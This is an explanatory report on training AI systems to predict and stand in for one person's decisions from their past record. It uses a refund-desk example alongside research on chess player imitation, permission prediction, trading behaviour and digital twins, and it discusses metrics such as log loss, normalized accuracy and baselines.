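# Learning One Person's Judgment from Their Past Decisions, and When to Ask Instead

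## What is a decision log, and what could be learned from it?

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf will often face decisions it has no instructions for. One option is to look at how that person decided similar cases and do the same. We call the person the *principal*, and the record of their past decisions, along with any notes about them, a *decision log*. Most people who have such a log never set out to make one. Expense software stores which claims a department head approved, for example, and a calendar stores which invitations its owner declined. With enough of these records, a model can learn to predict what the principal would decide next, and treating that prediction as the decision is then a small technical step.

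A manager at a fictional online kitchen equipment shop decides the refund requests that front-line staff pass up to her. She has decided 1,000 of them over two years. The shop now trains a system on those decisions, hoping it can decide future requests in her place.

### One entry in the log

Entry 412 is a fuller record than most shops would keep.

| Field | Entry 412 | In a typical real log |
|---|---|---|
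| Situation | A customer wants €180 back for a coffee grinder, 34 days after delivery; the shop's limit is 30. He writes that he was travelling, opened the box late and found the housing cracked. One photo. Two other refunds this year. | Partly there: the form and the account history, but not the manager's workload or what she knew from elsewhere |
| Options | Refuse; replace the grinder once the broken one comes back; give store credit; refund in full | Often missing, or a fixed menu |
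| Decision | Refuse | There |
| Stated reason | "Outside 30 days" | Often missing, or a code |
| Outcome | No order from this customer in the following year | Often missing; always missing for the options she turned down |

The other fields in a log can contain very little information. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) discusses the example of software that reads x-rays. Developers almost always train it on radiologists' diagnoses, because the patient's true condition is rarely on file. Even a biopsy result is often another expert's opinion. The situation field can also be incomplete. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but as far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, the data sets typically don't record how long the radiologist had been at work.

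The refund log has the same gap. The manager ruled on entry 412 at twenty to six on a Friday, with thirty-one requests still waiting. If the shop kept timestamps, they would show the hour, but nobody recorded how many requests were waiting.

Better record-keeping cannot complete the outcome field either. A log can show that the customer stopped ordering after the refusal, but not what he would have done if he had received a refund. The manager's stated reason, "outside 30 days", is true of the request, but she has waived the limit for other customers, so it cannot be her whole reason.

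Some logs are richer. The programming assistant in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records a developer's approvals and denials of its proposed actions, along with corrections, signs of how carefully the developer reviewed a change, and whether the change later passed its checks. It represents each proposed action as 13 numbers, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity and the count of earlier approvals and denials. The corrections are probably the most valuable part, since a denial alone doesn't show what the developer would have preferred. Hedwig can collect all this because the work happens inside the software, whereas much of what influences the manager at a refund desk happens outside it.

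### Four different things to learn

Suppose the shop asks for a system that "decides like the manager". This could mean at least four things, and each leads to a different ruling in entry 412.

The simplest of the four is what she would do on an ordinary day. With a long queue, she would check the date, see 34 days, refuse and move on. It is the only one the log records directly.

Another possible target is what the manager would decide on reflection. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) uses D(X) for the choice a person actually makes, where X is the features of the case and the person. D\*(X) is the choice the same person would make with all the information feasibly within reach at the time, a full understanding of the context and careful thought. Given ten quiet minutes, the manager would remember that the 30-day limit exists to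 stop people from using a grinder for months and then returning it, which didn't happen here if the box stayed shut. She would also see that the photo doesn't show who cracked the housing, and that this customer has already had two refunds. So she would offer a replacement once the broken grinder arrives, which would give an honest customer a working machine without giving a dishonest one cash.

The manager's preferences are a ranking of results, and they lead to a ruling only when combined with her beliefs about the facts. She wants people whose goods arrived broken to get their money back if they ask for it, and people who broke the goods themselves to bear the cost. The customer was honest, and the courier had dropped the parcel. If she had known that, she would have refunded him in full. She chose a replacement as a hedge because she wasn't sure who had broken the goods.

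Kleinberg and colleagues use the word "preferences" more loosely, for what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. This doesn't separate what a person would choose on reflection from what they want, which is harmless for many purposes. Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to manage it by keeping only a few small bags in the house, but the pantry orders more and bigger bags. Here the owner's deliberate choice matches what the owner wants, and both differ from the owner's behavior. With refunds, deliberate choice and want can differ because the manager is often unsure of the facts. A system that knew her aims and had better evidence about who broke the grinder could rule differently than she would, even if she had thought carefully.

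The last target is the decision that turns out best. Three weeks after the refusal, the manufacturer brought out a much better grinder. With €180 of store credit, the customer would have bought it from the shop and kept ordering coffee there for years. With cash, he would have bought it from a competitor, and he would have been lukewarm about a replacement of the old model. Store credit would therefore have been the best decision for the shop's later earnings from him, but nobody could have known that on the Friday. Ludwig and colleagues say that considered judgment "is not omniscience", and that later events do not turn a well-made decision into a bad one. Someone also has to choose how to measure the outcome. If the shop had measured the customer's trust in its word instead of its own earnings, a full refund might have been the best decision.

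The four answers for this one customer and grinder are refusal, replacement, full refund and store credit. In most of the 1,000 entries the four probably don't differ, since many requests are easy. That is convenient for the shop, but it also means that a system can match the manager's rulings on many entries without anyone finding out which of the four it has learned. This report later considers whether a shop should want her ordinary rulings at all.

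### Copying, inferring, and two kinds of error

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each decision in each situation. The manager's policy for requests that look like entry 412 might be 70% refuse, 15% replace, 10% store credit and 5% full refund. In symbols, a policy is π(d | x), the probability of decision d given situation x. We use probabilities because people do not always make the same decision on the same facts, and because two requests that look identical in the log may have looked different to the manager.

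*Behavioral cloning* means training a model to predict the principal's decision from the situation, and then letting the model decide. When the training data come from one person, the resulting model is a *copy* of that person. Cloning aims to reproduce the decision the person would ordinarily make. It requires enough examples of the manager refusing late requests, but no theory of why she refuses them.

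*Preference inference* works backward from her choices to what she wants. Roboticists call estimators that do this inverse models, and *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) presents them as a way to infer people's needs and desires from their behavior. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this inference to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure only how long a sound takes to return. To convert that time into a distance, the crew needs to know the speed of sound in water, which varies with temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring preferences from choices similarly requires a *choice model*, an assumption about how preferences and beliefs turn into choices, including mistakes.

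The refund log shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the manager refuses nearly every late request that reaches her on a Friday afternoon. If we assume she always acts on her aims, we would conclude that she cares a great deal about deadlines. If we allow for fatigue, the same refusals are only weak evidence about deadlines and fairly good evidence that she is tired. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Human bias in algorithm design* that an algorithm that learns preferences by watching behavior will miss them where psychological biases affect the choices.

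Errors come in two forms. *Bias* is error that pushes a person's decisions in the same direction each time. *Noise* is variation, without a relevant cause, in a person's decisions on the same case. Suppose the manager can refund any share of the price, and on reflection would refund 50% in a certain case. She receives that case on five different days, disguised so that she doesn't recognize it, and grants 30%, 30%, 40%, 20% and 30%. Her average of 30% is 20 percentage points below her considered judgment, which is bias, and the variation between 20% and 40% is noise.

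In the notation of Ludwig and colleagues, the error in a single decision is ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X), where D\*(X) is the right decision for case X. Bias is the average of ε over repeated rulings on the same case, and noise is the variation around that average. Anyone can detect noise by showing the manager the same case again, even without knowing the right decision. Detecting bias requires an estimate of D\*(X), which an ordinary log does not contain.

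People who work with choice data often make an assumption about ε(X)

instead of estimating it. Treating every recorded choice as what the person truly prefers sets ε(X) to zero. Traditional recommender systems, as Ludwig and colleagues describe them, make the weaker assumption that errors average out to zero once the system accounts for the person and the situation, so that people choose correctly apart from some noise. Neither assumption holds for a manager who turns down late requests every busy Friday and would regret many of those rulings on a quiet Monday.

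### Predicting a decision and speaking for someone

Researchers have already built systems that learn to decide from one user's record. The clearest example is deciding which personal data an AI assistant may share. An assistant booking a flight may need its user's passport number, and somebody has to decide whether the booking tool gets it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people 20 such questions each, with four possible answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share. They then built a model that predicts a user's later answers from their earlier ones and the answers of similar users. It was right about 85% of the time. This kind of record includes the situation, a fixed set of options and the decision, but not the reasons or the outcome. Unlike the refund log, it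 also includes the user's own instruction about when to ask again.

Predicting a user's permission decisions from their past ones is still mostly confined to research. Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Only one, by Wu and colleagues, predicted decisions from a limited set of the user's past choices; five others predicted them from context, such as the user's current request. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, and found that they mostly either prompted the user or left the judgment to a language model that reviews the action. Hedwig trains a small statistical classifier on the developer's approvals and denials, lets actions that score high enough go ahead without asking, and lists them afterwards in a summary of the session.

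The better-known examples are executives' AI doubles, and it is worth checking what each double is allowed to do. *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, June 2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. The "Jeremy Allaire skill" began as a writing assistant. Allaire then opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can talk to it "before they actually, you know, bring something to me", as he put it, so matters still go to him. The article describes a double that helps with drafts and holds conversations, and does not mention any power to approve or refuse anything. Its training material is also a poor decision log. Interviews and essays show how someone explains himself, but they seldom set out the options he had on a given day,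 which one he took and what came of it. The internal messages may contain some of that.

Klarna, a payments company, has a system closer to the refund desk. Eadicicco, in *Want to get ahead?*, reported for CNN that the company opened a telephone hotline in 2025 on which anyone can talk to an AI version of its chief executive, and that callers raise problems with refunds, among other subjects. By that account, the hotline is for conversation, not for granting refunds. Meta appears to separate conversation from tasks deliberately. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company's animated Mark Zuckerberg, meant for conversations with employees, is a separate project from a "CEO agent" that handles tasks for him.

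Allaire's double talks to the staff but leaves decisions to him. Mark Thomas, who runs an IT governance firm, does almost the opposite. He told IT Brew, in *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*, that his digital twin has "decision rights" and must pass any decision above a set threshold to a human. But he does not think such twins are ready to deal directly with clients and employees.

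The refund system would make decisions itself, and people seem willing to hand over work of that sort. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which 23 managers and workers imagined AI clones of managers. Participants repeatedly named routine approvals as a task to give away, including invoices, expense claims, leave and timesheets. One manager described such work as "high-frequency, low-risk, and rule-based". Because the clones were imagined, the workshops are evidence only of what people would be willing to delegate. Refund requests look like routine approvals at first glance, and entry 412 would have too. Allaire can correct a wrong impression his double gives an employee once the employee comes to see him, but when the refund system refuses the €180, the customer gets the refusal and the manager may never hear of it.

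## How is one person's decision-making copied from a log?

Training a copy means adjusting a model until it gives high probability to the decisions in the log. Suppose the log has N entries, and in entry i the manager made decision dᵢ in situation xᵢ. Training looks for the model settings θ that minimize

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log π_θ(dᵢ | xᵢ)

Log loss, which machine-learning papers also call cross-entropy, is the average negative log-probability the model gave to the logged decisions. An entry's loss is 0 if the model gave the manager's decision a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it gave a probability of one half. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes add the most.

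Here are three refund requests, with the model's probability for the manager's actual decision before and after some further training.

| Request | Her decision | Before | Penalty | After | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened kitchen scale, 12 days after delivery | Full refund | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Entry 412: cracked grinder, 34 days | Refuse | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Kettle that leaked on first use, 41 days | Full refund | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
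| Average | | | 1.15 | | 0.63 |

At first the model refuses nearly every late request. Training makes it more likely to grant late requests about faulty goods, which raises the penalty slightly on entry 412 and lowers it a lot on the kettle request. The average penalty falls by almost half. But if refusal is still the model's most likely ruling on the kettle, say at 0.55, its top choice is right on two of the three requests both before and after training. An improvement can lower the penalty without raising accuracy, and the two measures sometimes rank copies differently.

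The objective also teaches the model how often the manager decides each way on requests that look identical in the log. If the manager refused seven of ten such requests, and the model gives refusal probability p, the average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. How the system uses that probability is a separate choice. It can always make the most likely decision and refuse all ten, or decide at random with a 70% chance of refusal and refuse about seven.

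### Why her log is too small

A model with millions of adjustable weights can lower its penalty on 1,000 refund decisions by memorizing them. If entry 412 is the only request that mentions travelling, and it was refused, the model may learn to predict a refusal whenever a customer mentions travelling. This is called overfitting, and it makes predictions on new requests worse.

The standard approach is to train a model on many people's decisions first, then adapt it to one person. A *general model* trained on the rulings of hundreds of managers would already have learned that unopened goods within the limit get a refund almost everywhere. The manager's own log is then needed only to learn where she differs.

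Chess is a good place to test this because the website Lichess publishes billions of games, the board shows nearly everything relevant to a move, the rules fix the options, and the software records every choice. Researchers usually report *move matching*, the share of positions in which the player made the move the model rated most likely. Picking legal moves at random would match about 6%, according to *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026). Maia, an early general model of human play, has nine versions, each for a different skill level, and matches a little over half.

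### Retraining the whole model on one player

*Fine-tuning* means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of data. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned all of Maia's weights separately on the games of each of 400 players. Holding some layers fixed or starting from random weights gave worse results.

The personal model matched more moves than the general one only when a player's record was long enough. For players with 1,000 games, it matched 49.7% of moves and the general model matched 52.7%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspected overfitting. At 5,000 games the personal model was ahead, 55.0% to 53.2%, and at 40,000 it led by 58.0% to 52.8%.

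*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing 5,000 games of chess takes about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. At roughly 40 decisions a game, 5,000 games contain 200,000 decisions. The refund manager, who rules on 500 requests a year, would take 400 years to make that many.

The personal models were distinctive enough to identify people. Given 100 games by an unnamed player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 models on them and picked the one that matched the most moves, which was the right player's 98% of the time. When they used only blunders, they were right nearly 99% of the time, so the models had learned each player's characteristic mistakes as well as their good moves. Identifying players this reliably doesn't require very close imitation, because a small edge in accuracy adds up over many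 moves. A player makes about 4,000 decisions in 100 games, so a model that matches 55% of them matches 200 more than one that matches 50%, while chance shifts either total by only about 30.

### One vector per person

Training a separate model for each person takes a lot of computing. Instead, everyone can share one network, with each person represented by a *vector*, a short list of numbers that the network takes in along with the situation. To add a new person, training adjusts only their vector, using the same objective as before, and leaves the network unchanged. Because the vector has so few numbers, it can memorize much less of the person's log. In a refund system, some combinations of numbers might make the rulings stricter about dates and others might favor store credit, though nobody assigns these meanings in advance.

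Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, modeled 47,864 chess players by learning a vector of 256 numbers for each one. The numbers set how strongly to apply each of a set of shared adjustments to the network. On average, the adjusted model's move matched the player's 59.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the general model. On records of many different lengths, its accuracy was within one percentage point of that of models fine-tuned separately for each player, and it took about 13 seconds of processor time per player instead of 20 minutes. However, the shared adjustments added 5 million weights, so part of the improvement over the general model may come from having a bigger model.

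A vector needs far fewer decisions than a full fine-tune. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) fitted 32-number vectors to players the network had never seen. Fitting to ten decisions made predictions worse, fitting to about 60 made them neither better nor worse, and fitting to 500 lowered the average penalty by just under 1%. By that standard, the manager's 1,000 rulings are plenty to fit a vector, though the benefit might be small.

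### Borrowing from similar people

A good starting point for a new person's vector can greatly reduce the data needed to learn it. Tang and colleagues built a system called Maia4All on this idea. It begins with Maia-2, a general model that has eleven vectors, one for each skill band.

In the first stage, which they call enrichment, they picked *prototypes*, players with long records, from every band. Each prototype got a personal vector that began as a copy of their band's vector. Training then adjusted all the personal vectors and the network's weights together. Maia-2 had only needed to distinguish eleven groups, but after enrichment the network responded to differences between individuals.

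The second stage, democratization, adds a new player. A separate matching network, trained to identify which prototype made a given set of moves, scores how closely each prototype resembles the new player's games. The system averages the vectors of the closest matches, weighted by closeness, and uses the result as the new player's starting vector. Ordinary cloning on the new player's games then adjusts that vector while the rest of the network stays fixed. A few games are enough for a useful start because recognizing a player from a fixed list is easier than predicting moves.

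With 20 games, or 800 decisions, Maia4All raised the share of a player's moves it predicted correctly from 51.4% to 53.2%. The older method gained the same 1.8 points with 5,000 games, so Tang and colleagues call Maia4All 250 times more data-efficient. The comparison holds for short records, but with 40,000 games, full fine-tuning gained over five points.

Other tests show where the 1.8-point gain comes from. Without the enrichment stage, matching reached only 51.9%. With enrichment, but starting from the vector for the player's skill band instead of from similar prototypes, it reached 52.5%. The borrowed vector alone, before any training on the newcomer's games, gave 51.7%, so most of the gain required the person's own decisions. Retraining the whole network on the 20 games did slightly worse than adjusting only the vector, but with 500 games it did slightly better.

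The manager's log is about as long as 25 games of chess, within the range where Maia4All worked and full fine-tuning failed. But Maia4All also needs prototypes, which would require long logs from other managers. A company whose software runs refund desks at hundreds of shops might have enough of these, but a single shop would not. Chess players also all play the same game, while managers may sell different goods under different rules. Finally, the newcomers in the experiment were established players whose records Tang and colleagues had cut short, and real beginners may be less consistent.

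Carlson tried starting each new player from the average vector of their skill band. This removed the early harm, but the player's own first ten decisions contributed almost nothing. The penalty was already 0.81% lower before any fitting, and 0.83% lower after ten decisions. The copy at that point was a copy of people at the same level. A refund system that started this way would at first make decisions in her name by imitating other managers who resemble her.

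### Describing the person in a prompt

With a language model, the shop could skip training. It would put some of the manager's past rulings in the prompt, preferably those on the most similar requests, followed by the new request, and ask for her likely decision. Or it could supply a written profile saying that she is strict about dates, lenient when goods arrive broken, and reluctant to give cash to people who claim often. The model has already learned what a refund is, so the prompt only has to supply what is particular to her.

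With this method, a new ruling counts as soon as someone adds it, and the manager can read a profile and correct it, which she cannot do with 256 unlabelled numbers. But a profile contains what its writer believes about her decisions. Even if she writes it herself, it may be incomplete, just as "outside 30 days" was an incomplete reason for refusing entry 412. The material can also come from outside the log. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) describes how Park and colleagues built language-model agents of 1,052 people from interviews and surveys.

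A chess experiment from October 2026 compares prompting with fine-tuning. Badanin trained one model to follow written descriptions of style, including instructions to play like a named grandmaster, and fine-tuned separate models on 14 individual players. On 1,398 new games by the ten players who still compete, the fine-tuned models matched 55.5% of moves and the prompted model matched 54.6%. The prompted model spread its probability across moves slightly better, which gave it a lower average penalty (2.96 versus 2.98).

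This result may not carry over to the refund desk. The name worked because the training data included thousands of games labelled with it. No refund model has been trained on rulings labelled with this manager's name, so her rulings would have to go into the prompt as examples, which the experiment did not test.

The fine-tuning side of the comparison was also weak, and Badanin writes that the fine-tunes "mostly failed". The average gain across the 14 players was about 1.2 points, ranging from a gain of 3.2 for Hikaru Nakamura to a loss of 0.5 for Bobby Fischer. Badanin attributes this to a shortage of data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Alireza Firouzja had as many games as Nakamura, about 20,000, and gained only 0.4. Perhaps some players' moves are closer to what a general model of strong play already predicts. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also found that models were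 harder to personalize to grandmasters than to amateurs, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes the behavior of higher-rated players as more homogeneous.

### How much of the match is personal?

Most of a copy's correct predictions are ones that would be correct for people in general. Badanin tested this by giving the prompted model the wrong player's name or no name. Across 99 top players, the model matched 56.2% of moves with the right name, 55.0% with another top player's name and 54.7% with no name. The right name therefore added only 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points. A related model that used no names, but had more training on strong players' games, matched 55.8%.

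Better general models have brought larger gains. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one standard set of test positions, the original Maia matched players' moves 51.6% of the time and the paper's own Maia-3 matched them 57.1% of the time. Neither model uses any data about the individual beyond a skill rating. Carlson then gave a version of Maia-3 a chess engine's assessment of the candidate moves, and matching rose from 60.1% to 66.1% for the very strongest players in fast games. Adding a personal vector raised it by another 0.2 percentage points.

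Studies that found small personal gains mostly looked at elite players, while those that found large gains mostly looked at amateurs, so they can't show whether gains shrink as general models improve. They might shrink, because some of what the early fine-tunes learned about "the player" was really about chess. Skill did matter in Carlson's results, where the personal vector helped about five times as much, measured by the penalty, for the weakest group of club players as for the strongest. It helped most in the opening, where players have settled habits, and not at all when they had under ten seconds left. For nearly four in ten players rated above 2500, a personal vector predicted no better than a generic one.

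Hanna's study of eight elite players found a small but real personal part in their choice of moves. Each player's own vector predicted their moves better than any of the other seven did. The improvement over a generic model was tiny, equivalent to raising the probability of the actual move from 40% to about 40.3%. But when Hanna had the models play each other, one of the two methods tested brought the mix of openings much closer to that of the players' real games. The correct assignment of vectors to players gave the closest match of all 40,320 possible assignments.

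Carlson describes style as "a preference among reasonable moves", and refund decisions may well be similar. Nearly any manager would refund the unopened scale, but whether a customer with a doubtful claim gets a replacement or store credit depends more on who is deciding. So a high match rate on the refund log would not by itself show that the shop had copied its manager. To show that, the shop would need to compare the copy with a general model, and with copies of other managers, on the requests where managers disagree.

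### Does matching measure the right thing?

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) argues that move matching penalizes natural human variation. At the refund desk, for example, the manager's policy for requests like entry 412 gave refusal a 70% chance and the other three rulings 15%, 10% and 5%. A copy that draws its rulings from this same policy agrees with her next ruling only 52.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05²). A system that always refuses agrees 70% of the time, so it scores higher on matching even though it never gives the other three rulings.

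Sogliuzzo and colleagues propose comparing overall patterns instead. They represent each move by the board before and after it, compress these pairs onto a two-dimensional map, divide the map into a 15-by-15 grid, and compare how often the player's moves and the model's fall in each cell. The score is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for completely different ones. It distinguishes between players, since two sets of games by the same champion scored at most 0.069, while sets by different champions scored at least 0.101.

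Sogliuzzo and colleagues then tested copies of 16 champions. Fitting a vector for each champion raised move matching only from 45.0% to 45.5% and reduced the average difference in pattern from 0.159 to 0.141. Letting the model also search ahead before moving reduced the difference further, to 0.101, but move matching fell to 26.3%. They interpret the smaller difference as better imitation of style, but warn that search may just be smoothing the distribution.

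This warning is serious for anyone who wants to delegate decisions, because a measure of overall patterns doesn't show whether each case got the right decision. A refund system could refuse 70% of late requests, just as the manager does, but refuse the wrong customers. The average penalty from the start of this section avoids both problems. It is lowest for a copy that gives each decision its true probability in each situation, and it becomes infinite for the always-refuse system the first time the manager grants a refund.

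## How well do current systems predict one person's decisions?

Suppose a department head approves 95% of the expense claims she receives. A system that approves every claim will agree with her 95% of the time but never identify a claim she would have refused. A system's accuracy should therefore be compared with a baseline, the simplest of which is always guessing the person's most common decision.

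Counting approvals and refusals separately also helps. Out of 1,000 claims, the department head approves 950 and refuses 50, so a copy that approves everything is right 95% of the time. A copy that catches 40 of the 50 refusals but wrongly refuses 50 claims she would have approved is right only 94% of the time, yet most companies would prefer it.

It is also useful to compare a copy with a model that has no data about the person, because most of the copy's correct predictions may be correct for people in general, as they were in chess.

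The person's *self-consistency*, or how often they decide the same case the same way when they see it again, also matters. If the refund manager would reverse one in five of her own rulings, a copy that disagrees with one in five of them is not necessarily bad.

### Dividing accuracy by self-consistency

In research on this subject, a *digital twin* is usually a language model that has a lot of information about a real person and answers questions as that person would. Researchers often report its *normalized accuracy*, which is its accuracy divided by the person's self-consistency. A value of 1 means the twin predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

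*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, with 500 questions in total, so that other researchers could build and test LLM twins of the respondents. The first twins reached 71.7% accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was about 87.7% of the benchmark set by people's own repeated answers, which implies that people were about 82% consistent with themselves.

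Accuracy in these surveys includes partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 0.83. Random answers can therefore score well above half. For a decision with two options, such as approve or refuse, accuracy is the share of correct predictions.

Normalized accuracy can exceed 1 because a model doesn't have to reproduce the variation in a person's decisions. Suppose the manager sees the same refund request many times and refuses it 80% of the time. Two of her rulings agree if she refuses both times (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or neither time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so she agrees with herself 68% of the time. A model that always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18.

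For a repeated two-option decision with self-consistency s, the best possible accuracy is (1 + √(2s − 1))/2, or 0.80 when s = 0.68. Normalized accuracy can therefore exceed 1, so a score of 0.88 may be further from the best possible than it seems.

Normalizing can also make weak predictions look strong. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park et al., 2024) tested simulations of 1,052 Americans on many questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running opinion survey. On a question about public spending on health, the simulations had 70% accuracy and 91% normalized accuracy. But the correlation between predicted and actual answers was only 0.36, so the simulations were much worse at predicting how people's answers differed. On a question about special efforts to hire women, accuracy was 33%, but normalized accuracy was 58% because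 people often changed their own answers.

### Permission requests

Wu and colleagues tested their permission model on 7,563 "always share" or "never share" answers from 181 of the 205 people they recruited. Of these answers, 5,244 allowed the AI assistant to share the data, so a system that allowed everything would have been 69.3% accurate.

| System | Accuracy | Refusals predicted correctly | Permissions predicted correctly |
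|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 69.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Model without the user's past answers | 66.9% | 69% | 66% |
| Model with the user's past answers | 85.1% | 85% | 85% |

With only background information, such as the user's age, education and attitudes to privacy, the model was less accurate than allowing everything, but it correctly predicted more than two-thirds of the refusals. Adding the user's answers to one to four past queries raised accuracy to 77.7%, and adding the full history raised it to 85.1%.

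Wu and colleagues also report that the model was 94.4% accurate on the 25.9% of requests where it was confident. Its accuracy on the rest works out to about 82%. A system that acted only on the confident predictions would leave the user to decide nearly three-quarters of requests.

The 85.1% covers the easier part of the problem, because the test left out all "ask me next time" answers. When the data was necessary for the task, participants gave one of the two permanent answers only about 45% of the time on average. The excluded requests probably include many where people were unsure or wanted to decide each time.

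In some areas, repeating the user's previous answer in the same area might have done nearly as well as the model. For entertainment and smart-home requests, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything, so this rule would work for all of those people. The model scored 86.8% on entertainment and 80.1% on smart-home requests, but Wu and colleagues do not compare it with such a rule. They also did not ask people the same question twice, so they could not measure how consistently each person answers.

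Accuracy also varied widely from person to person. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users whom the model predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For one user, who allowed most requests in some areas and denied most in others, it was 49%. Accuracy also varied by type of data. The model was always right about sharing hobbies, on which people mostly agree, but only 59.1% accurate on payment details, where it wrongly predicted refusal for 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed.

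A newer permission model accounts for permissions that depend on others. For example, an assistant can't place an order unless it may also use the credit card. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) estimates the probability that a user grants a permission given that they have granted everything it depends on, then multiplies it by the probabilities of those earlier permissions. If the model gives 0.9 for adding goods to the cart, 0.7 for using the card and 0.8 for placing the order once both are allowed, the order gets 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. This method never predicts that a user would allow an order but not the card. A model that treated every permission separately broke such rules in 11% of its predictions.

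The model's accuracy on real people was modest. Cui and colleagues reused the permission study's data, training the model on 150 participants plus 500 fictional ones generated by ChatGPT, and tested it on 51 new people. The model had their background features but none of their past decisions. It ranked a permanently granted permission above one that users had not granted permanently about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

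It did worse when it had to answer yes or no. Its F1 score, which combines the proportion of its yeses that were right with the proportion of true yeses it found, was 0.406. If about a third of the true answers were "always share", as in Wu and colleagues' averages, answering yes every time would score about 0.5. The proportion in this test may have been different, but the result gives little reason to think that background facts can replace a decision log.

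### Trades on a prediction market

*BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used decisions that people had made with their own money, whereas the permission study asked people to imagine training an assistant. It reconstructed the trades of 2,000 accounts, called wallets, on Polymarket, a site where people bet on questions such as whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates. Language models predicted which side a wallet would finally back in a market, and whether a given trade would be a purchase or a sale. The test decisions came after those in the wallet's history, as they would in real use.

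Without any history, accuracy was about 53% for both final positions and the direction of trades. With history, the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 73.2% on positions and 75.4% on trade directions. It predicted positions best from a short written profile based on the wallet's past behavior, and trade directions best from the wallet's recent trades. With only the profile, it got 69.1% of trade directions right. A profile can record that a trader likes politics and takes sides early, but it leaves out what the trader did an hour ago.

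When Yang and colleagues replaced a wallet's profile with an unrelated one, predictions of final positions became less accurate, so the profile's benefit didn't come merely from making the prompt longer. In a smaller test on 100 wallets, a modest amount of history produced most of the improvement in predicting final positions, while predictions of trades kept improving as the history grew. Final positions were generally harder to predict for wallets active in more markets, perhaps because their owners behaved differently from one subject to another.

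It is less clear how much of this accuracy reflects insight into particular decisions. A wallet can't sell what it hasn't bought, and it can hold a position until the market settles, so purchases may well outnumber sales. If 75% of a wallet's trades were purchases, always guessing "buy" would match GPT-5.4's average accuracy. Yang and colleagues report neither this baseline nor the traders' self-consistency. Self-consistency would be hard to measure because the same market situation rarely comes up twice.

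A wallet's trades may also come from several people or a program rather than one person. Yang and colleagues ended their data at the end of 2025 because trading volume jumped in January 2026, plausibly due to automated trading. For a refund desk, it is useful to know that past decisions helped predict a large set of real choices, but the size of the gain is harder to apply to refunds.

### Digital twins and the people they represent

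Survey answers resemble a manager's rulings less than trades or permissions do, but research on digital twins includes comparisons that the decision studies lack. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies. They compared people's responses with their twins' on 164 measures, including willingness to share a news article and likelihood of applying for a job. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

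| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 was too small to distinguish from chance. With no information about the person, the model still achieved nearly 90% of the full twin's advantage over random answers. The score of 0.748 therefore mostly measures how well GPT-4.1 predicts people in general.

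The full data did improve the correlation, which shows whether the twins' answers put people in the right order on a question. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographics might answer 3 for both, and a model with the full data 3 and 5. Both models are wrong by one point on average, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. A refund system could likewise learn that one manager is stricter than another and still be too lenient for both. If it were too lenient by a constant amount, a few of the managers' real rulings might be enough to correct it.

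On average, a twin's answer was also closer to the answer of a model with no personal data (0.175 of the scale away) than to the answer of the person it was supposed to represent (0.252 away). The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 measures.

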